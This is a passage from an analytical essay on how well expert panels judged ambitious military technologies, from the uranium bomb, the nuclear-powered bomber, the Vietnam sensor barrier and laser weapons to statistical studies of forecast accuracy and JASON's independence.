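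Historians disagree about why the United States waited until 1954. Perry blames "cultural resistance" in an air force attached to its bombers, though he adds that opponents also questioned the technology and cited the lack of a formal requirement or an obvious Soviet threat. Gainor argues that weak early bombs and real technical difficulties mattered more. His explanation is more convincing for the 1940s, when the missile would have been far too inaccurate for the bomb it carried. Perry's is more plausible for the period after November 1952, when the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb.

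While rockets were delayed, support went to winged missiles that did badly. The air force's early rocket programme, MX-774, ended in 1949 after only three launches, but winged missiles continued to receive support and looked like a more natural step from aircraft. Snark was in service for only about two years, and Navaho never entered service.

### Where the reasoning failed

The turbine committee's estimate of 13 pounds per horsepower and the British specialists' estimate of a 60-tonne rocket were both reasonable, but for the wrong designs. In each case, the experts assumed the design they knew best was representative of every possible design, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped. The physicists who reviewed beam weapons in 1987 were less likely to make this mistake because they examined several designs, and any laser they left out would have faced the same distances and the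 same shielded missiles.

Experts also treated the performance of existing components as fixed. This mattered most when a small improvement was enough to make the whole system work, as with Whittle's compressor and turbine. But reviewers cannot assume that every weak component will improve, because that assumption would justify almost any proposal. Whittle could explain which losses he expected to reduce and how. The hafnium bomb's supporters had no comparable answer, because better equipment would not have changed the energy budget.

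Some of the crucial advances came from neighbouring fields. Dawson (1991), in *Engines and Innovation*, points out that jet engines borrowed from the supercharger, a compressor that feeds extra air to a piston engine. General Electric had already developed alloys for turbines that ran on hot exhaust gas. In 1935 leading aerodynamicists met in Rome to discuss flight near and above the speed of sound, where propellers would be no use, but engine manufacturers took no notice. Bush was thinking mainly about rockets and guidance, but physicists working on bombs made the biggest change to the accuracy requirement. Atlas also drew on the rocket engine of Navaho, a failed competitor.

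The critics of the jet engine and the V-2 also did not know what their rivals had built. This does not explain Bush's mistake, because no foreign intercontinental missile existed in 1945.

Secrecy between allies and within the United States did further harm. In early 1941 General Henry Arnold, head of the army's air forces, asked Bush to set up a committee on jet propulsion. Bush left out the aircraft-engine companies, apparently because they had an interest in keeping piston engines, and brought in three makers of steam turbines instead. Arnold saw Whittle's engine in Britain that April, but the British insisted on such tight secrecy that most of the committee learned few details. All three manufacturers chose axial compressors, which push air through many rows of blades and were very difficult to build. They did not know that Whittle had succeeded with a simpler centrifugal type, which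 flings air outwards from a spinning wheel. Only one of their three engines reached flight testing before the war ended. Dawson thinks the engine companies would have been more likely to suggest a centrifugal compressor, because they used that type in their superchargers.

Jacobs's group at Langley, meanwhile, spent two years on a hybrid in which a piston engine drove the compressor. The laboratory heard nothing definite about the British engine until the summer of 1943, after the army had cancelled the project. Northrop's engineers were also poorly informed. When Whittle visited them in June 1942, he assumed they had read the reports Britain had sent to Washington. Vladimir Pavlecka, who led the work, recalled telling Whittle he had never seen them, and Whittle calling him a liar.

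## When experts endorsed an ambitious weapon, were they right?

In the summer of 1941, a group of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb would work. Their report is probably the most important case of experts correctly endorsing a weapon. Later panels saw promise in a nuclear-powered bomber, an electronic barrier in Vietnam and laser weapons, but those projects had much worse results.

### The uranium bomb

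Britain set up the MAUD Committee in spring 1940 to find out whether a nuclear weapon was possible. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, experiments that spring had not settled whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Many physicists assumed that a bomb would need tons of ordinary uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. But Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb could be small enough to carry if it were made from uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of ordinary uranium.

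The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had started with "more skepticism than belief", but it recommended work on the bomb at the highest priority. The table compares its estimates with the Hiroshima bomb and with the American plant that separated uranium-235 by the committee's preferred method.

| | MAUD estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the bomb | 25 pounds | roughly six times as much |
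| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | about 15,000 tons |
| Separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | about $500 million |
| Material for the first bomb | end of 1943 | July 1945 |

Every estimate was badly wrong. The cost comparison is rough because the two plants differed in size, but the committee was clearly far too optimistic about the engineering. The committee was still right that the bomb would work, because its estimates could be far off without changing that conclusion. Even with six times as much uranium as estimated, the bomb fitted into an existing aircraft. The committee had written that its estimate of the critical mass (the smallest amount that can explode) was very unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the general conclusion.

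American reviewers were more hesitant. A National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported three times in 1941. In the May report, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton began his list of military uses with radioactive material scattered from aircraft, which he thought possible from 1943, and power for submarines and ships. He did not expect bombs before 1945. The July report disappointed Vannevar Bush, but a few days later he received a draft of the British report. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, credits the draft with turning the effort round, because it contained specific plans from scientists whom Bush and President Roosevelt trusted.

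Bush then told Compton's committee to work out the bomb's critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British figures. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that within a few years atomic bombs might become the "predominant factor in military action". It gave a range for the critical mass, with an upper limit fifty times the lower one, and the true value fell within that range. It thought bombs could be available in three or four years if the country made every effort, and the first was ready in a little under four. The Americans took the bomb seriously later than the British did, but they estimated more accurately how long it would take to build.

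The British estimate could persuade sceptics because it started from quantities that physicists could measure in a laboratory, such as how readily uranium nuclei split. The committee used these to calculate the critical mass, then the size of the plant, then its cost. Engineers from two large companies estimated the time required. Sceptics could look for a mistake in any step and judge whether it was large enough to matter. This was especially useful because, as the committee admitted, nobody could test the bomb on a small scale.

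The committee also expected the bomb to be decisive in the war. It came too late to be decisive against Germany, which surrendered in May 1945, and historians still argue about how much it contributed to Japan's surrender that August. But it was plainly worth having militarily, since matching even the committee's low estimate of 1,800 tons would take 360 flights by aircraft carrying 5 tons of bombs each.

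### The nuclear-powered bomber

The wartime project's success made other uses of nuclear energy seem achievable soon. In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began paying for studies of a bomber that would heat the air in its jet engines with a reactor instead of burning fuel. It could have reached any target in the world without refuelling. But the reactor had to run extremely hot and fit inside the aircraft, and the shielding that protected the crew from radiation had to be light enough for takeoff.

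The air force said in 1947 that it could demonstrate nuclear flight in five years. J. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists thought this schedule, and perhaps the whole idea, bordered on lunacy, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024). To settle the matter, the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American reactor research, hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assemble a panel, the Lexington Project, in 1948.

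The panel found a "strong probability" that some version of nuclear-powered flight could be achieved with enough money and skilled people. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it expected this to take at least 15 years and $1 billion. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the programme, puts the estimate at 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. The panel also warned that guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete by then, and that any crash site would be uninhabitable. The air force quoted the finding of a "strong probability", while its opponents quoted the warning about crashes.

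On 30 December 1955 a reactor in Idaho powered a jet engine without chemical fuel, the first time anyone had done this. But nobody had tried to make the 80-ton assembly light enough to fly, and it gave off more gamma radiation than expected, so an aircraft would need even heavier shielding. The government built an $8 million hangar for an aircraft of at least 300 tons but never used the hangar. In December 1958 the commission ruled out test flights from Idaho, so any aircraft would have had to take off from the coast or an island and stay over the sea.

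President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. It had cost about $1.04 billion and produced neither a nuclear-powered flight nor a prototype aircraft, according to the *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* by GAO, Congress's auditors.

Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) concludes that the sceptical physicists were right, but the record only shows that they were right about the air force's five-year schedule. The Lexington panel's verdict on feasibility can't be judged right or wrong, because the panel had allowed at least 15 years and Kennedy stopped the work after twelve and a half. Supporters were then promising a flight in 1963, 15 years after the panel's report, for less than $200 million more. They had made such promises before, so there was little reason to believe them.

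The bomber's usefulness is easier to judge. Even its supporters in Congress accepted that the 1963 aircraft would be a slow showpiece, unfit for combat. Missiles had improved greatly, as the panel had warned they might, and ordinary bombers had improved too. In early 1949, less than six months after the panel reported, an American bomber flew non-stop round the world by refuelling in the air. The nuclear bomber's main advantage was range, and tanker aircraft could give ordinary bombers the range they needed much more cheaply. In a working paper for the project, MIT had assumed that bombing targets deep in enemy territory would probably require nuclear power.

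Fear of the Soviet Union kept the programme going longer, as it did with the hafnium bomb. In December 1958 Aviation Week reported that the Soviets were already flight-testing a nuclear bomber. *1958*, the magazine's look back at that story, calls the report an elaborate hoax that helped extend American funding for a few more years.

### The electronic barrier in Vietnam

In 1966 JASON proposed a way to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the routes through Laos that carried North Vietnamese soldiers and supplies to the war in the South. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) described a system that would need few troops on the ground. Aircraft would scatter small mines and microphones over the trails and roads. Patrol aircraft would listen day and night for trucks and exploding mines, and call in bombers.

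JASON was judging its own invention. Deitchman recalled in *An Insider's Account* that he and five JASON members devised the basic scheme in one afternoon at a girls' school. Even so, the study was frank about the difficulties. JASON thought that the first version might be ready about a year after approval and cost about $800 million a year to run, but that the North Vietnamese would probably find countermeasures within a few months. These might include sweeping the mines, fooling the microphones and bringing in more anti-aircraft guns. JASON recommended building this version only as the first stage of a barrier that engineers would keep improving.

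The plan called for 20 million mines a month to stop an assumed 7,000 soldiers a month, or nearly 3,000 mines per soldier.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, approved a version of JASON's plan within weeks. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that has published JASON's Vietnam-era work, says the study strongly influenced his view of the war. The air force had sensors working along the Ho Chi Minh Trail by about the end of 1967, a few months later than JASON had hoped. It ran the system, called Igloo White, until early 1973, with a computer centre in Thailand processing the signals. But the services concentrated on trucks and never laid minefields on the scale JASON wanted. They also started a line of manned strongpoints near the border between North and South Vietnam but did not finish it.

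In early 1968 the sensors worked well enough to help American marines at Khe Sanh, a besieged base, aim artillery at troops they could not see. Their effect on the trail is much harder to establish. The air force claimed to have destroyed many thousands of trucks, but in 1971 staff of a Senate subcommittee noted that its claims for the previous year far exceeded the number of trucks American diplomats believed North Vietnam owned. In spring 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with hundreds of tanks, some of which had come down the trail. Defenders of the system say that it influenced the course of the war and was a forerunner of today's military networks of sensors and aircraft.

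Deitchman and colleagues had foreseen a problem with both arguments. Nobody knew how much traffic there was before the barrier, and supplies already on the way south would hide the effect of even a perfect barrier for some time. Nobody can say how many more tanks would have arrived without the barrier.

JASON made no obvious mistake about the physics, and its engineering schedule was close. It predicted that North Vietnam would respond, but underestimated how much the North would endure to keep supplies moving. JASON had hoped that a barrier might let the war taper off, but fighting continued for nearly nine years, until the North won. The system the air force built therefore succeeded technically but failed at its larger purpose, although it never fully tested JASON's plan.

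### The 2007 report on laser weapons

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already predicted in a 2001 report that high-power lasers could change military operations "in dramatic ways", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Promise and Problems of Laser Weapons*.

Six years later the Defense Science Board (2007) again described directed energy as a potential "game changer". In the next sentence the board admitted that years of investment had not produced one operational high-energy laser, though people often quote the phrase as a prediction that lasers would transform warfare. The board listed nine programmes that in 2001 had been expected to lead to working weapons within five to twenty years. The Pentagon had since cancelled, dropped or delayed most of them. The board also recalled that in the early 1970s the air force had cancelled a short-range missile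 partly because it expected fighters to carry lasers soon, but fighters still had none more than 30 years later.

The board nevertheless made new forecasts, and several can be checked.

| Use | Forecast in December 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne chemical laser against missiles in the boost phase | test in 2009 | successful test in February 2010 |
| Laser of tens of kilowatts against small boats | prototype in 2 years | the navy put a 30-kilowatt laser on a ship in 2014 |
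| Chemical laser against rockets and mortar shells | ready to field in 18 months | the army never fielded one |
| Solid-state laser against rockets and mortar shells | demonstration in 4 to 5 years | an army laser shot down mortar shells in late 2013 |
| Free-electron laser of 1 to 3 megawatts to defend ships | prototype in 2020 | the navy never built one |

The board's forecasts for demonstrations were fairly good. It supported work on a 100-kilowatt solid-state laser when, by its account, laboratory lasers were producing 15 to 40 kilowatts for a few seconds. Engineers passed 100 kilowatts in a laboratory in 2009. The board's worst technical forecast was for the free-electron laser, which had reached only 14 kilowatts and needed to be at least 70 times as powerful. The chemical laser for shooting down rockets was probably feasible, since an earlier version had already shot some down. But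 soldiers did not want to haul toxic, corrosive chemicals around a battlefield, and the army had cancelled the earlier version before the board reported.

The board recommended using lasers against drones, which is how they have since entered combat. It called this a "near-term application" because drones are relatively fragile. Lasers first shot down drones in war about 17 years later, and they still only supplement other defences. As of late 2026, lasers have not transformed warfare, but the "game changer" claim had no deadline, so it cannot be scored as right or wrong.

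The same report contains an even clearer example of a weapon that worked but went unused. The Active Denial System heats people's skin with a beam of very short radio waves, causing enough pain to make them flee. By 2007 testers had fired it at volunteers 3,500 times without a significant injury, and army units had asked for it. Pentagon officials refused to send it to Iraq for use around detainees because they thought doing so was politically untenable. The military took one to Afghanistan in 2010 and brought it home unused.

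### Feasibility against usefulness

These cases give only weak support to the idea that experts can tell whether a weapon will work but not whether it will be worth having, though a handful of famous examples cannot settle the question. The barrier and the chemical laser against rockets fit the idea well. The Lexington panel does not, because its warning about missiles came true while its verdict on feasibility remains untested. The MAUD Committee was right on both questions, as was the Teapot Committee when it backed the intercontinental missile in 1954.

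Panels may also look better on feasibility because they tend to make weaker claims about it. A short flight by an aircraft with no military value could have counted as "some version" of nuclear flight. JASON wrote only that its barrier "may be possible". Endorsements this loose are very hard to prove wrong. The Defense Science Board was wrong when it predicted a specific power level and year for the free-electron laser.

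Usefulness is still harder to forecast in one respect, because it depends on what rivals and opponents do while engineers are building the weapon. A reactor that can power a jet engine in 1955 can still do so in 1961, but by then a missile may do the bomber's job. Forecasts of usefulness are safest when the new weapon's advantage is very large. If the uranium bomb had been only a tenth as powerful as the MAUD Committee estimated, it would still have replaced 36 bomber flights. The nuclear-powered bomber had no such margin over an ordinary bomber refuelled by a tanker.

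In several of these cases, the panel asked whether the weapon would be useful, and nobody answered properly. The Defense Science Board called the lack of cost-benefit studies the most fundamental obstacle to deciding which directed-energy weapons deserved priority. After the Lexington report, the Atomic Energy Commission asked the Pentagon what military value a nuclear aircraft would have. According to GAO, it asked in December 1948 and again two years later, and got its answer in March 1951. The Pentagon replied that a military requirement existed and that reactors for making bomb material should come first. By then the air force and the commission had begun choosing contractors.

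## What do statistical studies of military technology forecasts show?

A few researchers have collected long lists of old forecasts and checked every item, to avoid relying on famous cases. In the best-known study of military technology, forecasts from the 1990s scored 76%. A wider study of technology forecasts found that only 14% of long-range forecasts succeeded, but it used a much stricter test of timing.

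### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many American writers tried to describe how armies would fight in 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, checked how accurate those descriptions were. They used five sources that gave enough technical detail and a clear date: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a thriller by an army intelligence officer.

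Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air technologies, and anything too secret or too vague to check. This left 81 statements, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. They turned conditional statements, such as that a technology might be possible by 2020 if research went well, into plain predictions that the technology would exist.

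Ten senior civilian technologists from the US Army graded the forecasts independently, each covering only the fields they knew. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built a complete system that passed its tests, put one on sale or started using one, even experimentally. The system did not need to have worked in battle. Graders could also give partial credit, and most of those whose marks the study prints gave half a point to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

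The average score was 0.76. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were correct. The figure rises to 89% under the most generous measure, which counted statements that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still attracting investment. That is a weak test, because a technology can attract investment for decades without working as intended, as anti-missile lasers have.

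In a paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76% or better, depending on the definition. The figure matches the 2018 average, so it should not be treated as an independent result.

### Information and physical technologies

The scores varied widely between types of technology.

| Type of technology | Average score |
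|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference about 0.4% of the time, or 3.5% with a slightly stricter definition of a correct forecast. Their test treated the statements as independent, but several were about drones or battlefield networks and would tend to be right or wrong together, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than those percentages suggest.

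The lowest-scoring type is the most relevant to the weapons that panels review. It had only nine statements, five of them about lasers, electromagnetic guns or radio-frequency weapons. Two of the five contradicted each other. The thriller had an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon predicted that no ground or air platform would have one.

Albright (2002) found a similar divide in an earlier study, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* It examined 100 innovations that the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in a 1967 book as "very likely" by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. About 45% of the forecasts were accurate. Albright reports that the figure was about 80% in computers and communication but no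 higher than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included defence. One of the four worst-rated forecasts was a cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because they were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argued that weapons follow trends too. He compared weapons from bows to tanks by the energy they could direct at a target each second, relative to their weight. This ratio doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years since then. But a trend across many weapons can't show whether a particular new one will work.

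Kott also pointed out that the 2018 study had tested only forecasts of features, not of performance. A forecast such as "Some tank munitions will be laser-guided" can be true whatever the munitions' range, but panels' verdicts often depend on performance figures such as range. For example, a forecast that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy a missile could have scored well because of the Airborne Laser, even though that laser's range was too short for its mission.

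### Whether and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied forecasts about technology in general. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project began with 310 forecasts that could be checked against later events. In a 2012 extension for the Pentagon, analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055.

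Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method, subject and place of publication. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts, such as extrapolated trends, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is some evidence against the common belief that technology always takes longer than experts expect, though this pattern may not hold for forecasts by a weapon's promoters.

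Kott and Perconti report that in the study by Fye and colleagues, 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% when they looked further. The difference between the 14% and Kott and Perconti's own 76% is partly due to the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon, before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, the horizon is 24 years and the margin about seven, so the event would have to happen between late 2012 and early 2027. A technology that arrived in 2005 would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which accepted any date up to 2020.

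The MAUD Committee's forecast would also have counted as wrong under the stricter rule. The committee correctly judged that a uranium bomb was feasible, but the bomb took about a year and a half longer than the two and a half years the committee had forecast, which is twice the error the rule allows.

### How a high hit rate can mislead

A hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true, depends heavily on how difficult the forecasts were. For example, a magazine might publish 100 forecasts about the army of 2040, of which 80 are safe (soldiers will use more drones) and 20 are ambitious (lasers in orbit will stop intercontinental missiles).

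| Type of forecast | Number | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Ambitious | 20 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The magazine's overall score is 80%, but a minister deciding whether to pay for the orbiting laser should look at its ambitious forecasts, all of which were wrong. A rival that simply said "yes" to every safe item and "no" to every ambitious one would have scored 100%. If five of the ambitious technologies had arrived, the rival would still have scored 95%, despite wrongly dismissing all five.

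Some forecasts on Kott and Perconti's list look safe. One was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Another was that some system would defend against shorter-range missiles, which the American Patriot had already tried to do in the 1991 Gulf War. Others were much bolder, such as an armoured exoskeleton and a combat vehicle that would travel without touching the ground. Kott and Perconti did not rate the forecasts for difficulty, so we can't tell how much of the 76% came from easy ones.

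A hit rate also leaves out developments that nobody forecast, which Kott and Perconti called perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. O'Hanlon, whose book supplied 33 of the statements, reviewed his own record in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon 2018). He judged that his estimates had been mostly right in their general thrust, though some changes came faster or slower than he had expected. But he admitted that he had not adequately foreseen how vulnerable computers would be to attack, which he thought might be the most consequential development of the period. Two of Kott and Perconti's other sources did predict computer attacks.

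### A panel's forecasts

A hit rate for published forecasts cannot serve as a hit rate for review panels, because the tasks are too different. Forecasters who publish books and articles choose their own subjects and can avoid difficult questions. A panel reviewing a contested weapon has to answer its sponsor's question, often with access to the programme's data.

STAR21, a study the National Research Council (part of the National Academies) completed for the US Army in 1992, comes closer. Its committees forecast progress about 15 years ahead in fields from electronics to armour, and up to 30 years ahead in basic research. In *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008), senior army scientists gave STAR21 a C overall. The table counts the topics listed in the assessment's appendix.

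| Graders' judgement | Topics |
|---|---|
| About right | 28 |
| Progress was faster than forecast | 6 |
| Progress was slower than forecast | 27 |
| Wrong | 23 |
| Missed by the study | 22 |

Leaving out the missed topics, a third of the forecasts were about right. The share rises to 40% if it includes technologies that progressed faster than forecast, which Kott and Perconti also counted as successes. That is still far below 76%, although some of the technologies that progressed more slowly would probably have earned partial credit. Electromagnetic guns were among the slower technologies, and the forecast for free-electron lasers to destroy missiles was among those that were wrong.

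The largest omissions were in computing and communications. The committees correctly forecast the speed of computers but missed the World Wide Web, the wireless revolution and the spread of personal computers. Forecasts about information technology may come true more often than others, but forecasters can still miss major developments in that field, since they can correctly extend a trend in processor speed without foreseeing how people will use the processors.

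The graders also made questionable judgements. They marked the forecast about neural networks wrong because the army had not adopted them. That was fair for a 15-year forecast, but neural networks have since become the basis of modern AI. The graders wrote that RISC, a simplified processor design, "came and went", when most of the world's mobile phones already used such processors.

### What the critics of these studies say

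Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, examined the studies by Kott and Perconti, Albright, and Fye and colleagues to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. It concluded that the studies offered little of value, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to check, and was about 10 parts per million too high.

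Kott and Perconti dealt with part of this problem by dropping the vaguest statements, setting a standard for when a technology counted as ready, and using several graders. But they acknowledged that graders still had to guess what some writers had meant. Dropping vague statements also means the results apply only to people who make fairly clear forecasts.

Open Philanthropy's objection about missing probabilities is harder to answer. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she gave each event a 50% chance, but badly if she gave it 90%. Kott and Perconti removed the writers' caveats, which made it impossible to tell these cases apart. Kahn and Wiener did give some indication of how likely they thought their 100 innovations were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these were very likely. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations,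 with odds that Muehlhauser reads as a chance of up to 83%, so he inferred that they gave each of the 100 a higher chance than that. Since only about 45% of the 100 came true, Kahn and Wiener were probably very overconfident, though their wording leaves some doubt.

Open Philanthropy also wanted a baseline, such as a poll taken when the forecasts were made, to show how hard the forecasts were to get right. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Open Philanthropy found the comparison unconvincing. Random guessing is a low standard, since an informed person could do better by assuming that existing trends will continue.

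Hindsight is also a problem, because graders who know what happened may read a vague old forecast as a description of something that now exists. Using ten graders reduces the effect of one person's mistakes but not of hindsight that they all share. Kott and Perconti could have tested for this by mixing in invented forecasts and counting how many the graders marked as true. They and their graders also worked for an army that uses such forecasts to plan research, which gave them some reason to want good results. However, they published all 81 statements, so anyone can grade them again now that 2020 has passed.

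### Applying the figures to one weapon

An official estimating a new beam weapon's chance of success should start from the 50% figure for weapons that hit targets in sight rather than from 76%. But the 50% figure comes from only nine statements, and a laser could pass the test used for those statements without meeting its mission requirement. Officials also tend to send panels the proposals they already doubt, which probably lowers the chance further. The official should then give much more weight to the performance gap and the likely countermeasures than to any average.

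## Which review practices went with correct verdicts?

An official who cannot check the physics of a weapon can still check how the reviewers did their work. The table compares twelve of the reviews from earlier sections on nine practices:

- Mission: the reviewers stated the performance that the job required.
- Gap: they compared the new technology's performance, in numbers, with what it had to match.
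- Mechanism: they checked whether the claimed effect agreed with known physics.
- Replication: independent experts repeated a disputed measurement or calculation.
- Countermeasures: the reviewers considered how an opponent would respond.
- Designs: they considered more than one way to build the weapon.
- Secrets: they saw relevant secret information.
- Independence: neither the customer nor the programme chose them, and they were not judging their own idea.
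- Date: they named a date, or another condition that later events could check.

A blank means that the practice did not apply or that published accounts leave the answer unclear.

| Review | Result | Mission | Gap | Mechanism | Replication | Countermeasures | Designs | Secrets | Independence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam weapons, American Physical Society, 1987 | correct dismissal | yes | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
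| Airborne Laser, American Physical Society, 2003 | correct about range | yes | yes | | | part | yes | | yes | part |
| Hafnium bomb, JASON, 1999 | correct dismissal | part | no | yes | part | | | | yes | yes |
| Gravitational waves, JASON, 2008 | correct dismissal so far | | | yes | | | | | yes | no |
| Uranium bomb, MAUD Committee, 1941 | correct endorsement | yes | | yes | part | | yes | yes | no | yes |
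| Uranium bomb, National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | correct endorsement | yes | | yes | yes | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Intercontinental missile, Teapot Committee, 1954 | correct endorsement | yes | | | | | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gas turbines, National Academy of Sciences, 1940 | wrong dismissal for aircraft | part | yes | | | | no | no | yes | yes |
| V-2 rocket, Lindemann, 1943 | wrong dismissal | no | | | | | no | yes | no | yes |
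| Nuclear-powered bomber, Lexington Project, 1948 | unscored | no | | | | | | | yes | part |
| Vietnam barrier, JASON, 1966 | worked, but failed at its purpose | yes | no | | | yes | | | no | yes |
| Laser weapons, Defense Science Board, 2007 | mixed | part | part | | | | yes | | no | yes |

Lindemann was one adviser, not a panel, but the table would otherwise contain only one clearly wrong dismissal.

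Reviewers who were wrong also used several of these practices. The turbine committee was independent, gave precise figures and limited its verdict to existing materials, a condition that others could later check. Lindemann had access to secret intelligence. Governments chose the members of the MAUD and Teapot committees, yet both committees were right.

Considering several designs and stating the mission requirement in full are the two practices that best separate the correct reviews from the failures. Neither Lindemann nor the turbine committee seriously considered a design other than the kind they knew, and neither properly worked out what the job required. Of the seven correct reviews, at least four followed the first practice and five followed the second.

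This is weak evidence. Nine reviews had a clear result, and four of them considered several designs. If those four had been picked at random, there would still be a 28% chance (10 of the 36 possible pairs) that neither of the two failures was among them. With nine practices to compare, luck could easily produce a pattern like this somewhere in the table. Hindsight also affects the marks. The 1987 physicists left out the solid-state lasers that armies now buy, but they get a "yes" for designs because the omission did not change their verdict on missiles. The turbine committee gets a "no" because what it left out did change its verdict.

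The questions also differed in difficulty. Almost any competent physicist would have rejected military gravitational waves, whatever procedure the panel followed. A dozen chosen cases can therefore show patterns but not causes. A better reason to ask for several designs is that the reasoning of the turbine committee and the cordite specialists shows the mistake of considering only one. Asking them "what else could they build?" might have exposed it.

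Naming a date lets other people check whether a verdict was right, but it does not make the verdict more likely to be right.

### How JASON protects its independence

JASON has gone further than most panels to keep its customers from choosing its members. Its management invites new members, who stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. Finkbeiner reported in 2011 that the incoming head had already served 14 years, less than the median. The Pentagon chose its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry.

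JASON negotiates with sponsors until each question they bring is specific and answerable. It declines work it thinks it cannot do well, such as social science studies of insurgents. Members have little financial reason to please a sponsor. They earned $850 a day in 2004 and, by Finkbeiner's account, could have made ten times as much advising industry.

The group as a whole is less secure, because its budget is the total of the studies that agencies order. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told JASON to admit three people. When JASON replied that they did not meet its criteria, DARPA ended their 42-year relationship. At the time, the Pentagon supplied $1.5 million of JASON's $3.75 million annual budget, according to the Nautilus Institute. JASON kept control of its membership, and it survived because the office above DARPA gave it a new contract that June. DARPA also funded the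 hafnium programme after JASON had dismissed the idea, but Finkbeiner attributes the break only to the dispute over members.

That higher office nearly closed JASON in 2019. The non-profit MITRE manages the group under an umbrella contract, which lets any government agency order a study without negotiating from scratch. The Pentagon had invited bids for a new five-year contract but cancelled the competition three days before the old one expired (Aftergood 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). It offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have ended other agencies' access to JASON too.

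When the Pentagon ended its contract with the JASON advisory group, a spokesperson said that the department now needed only one study and that the change made economic sense, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019). By POGO's figures, JASON cost about $7 million a year and produced 12 to 15 reports, or roughly $500,000 per report. The agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories took over the contract within weeks. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to keep using the group. When the Pentagon requested no money for it the next year, Congress authorised $3 million for its overheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

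JASON is still working. In 2021 MITRE won a new umbrella contract worth up to $47 million, according to HigherGov. Its ordering period ended on 27 August 2026, but an order from March 2026 provides up to $7 million for support until the end of February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage the group after the MITRE contract. It intended to consider only federally funded research centres and research centres attached to universities, because it wanted unbiased research (HigherGov).

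This kind of independence has been limited. Sponsors cannot choose who conducts a study, but they choose what it asks, whether to publish it and whether to commission another. JASON has twice survived losing a sponsor because another part of the government wanted its advice.

### The case against outsiders

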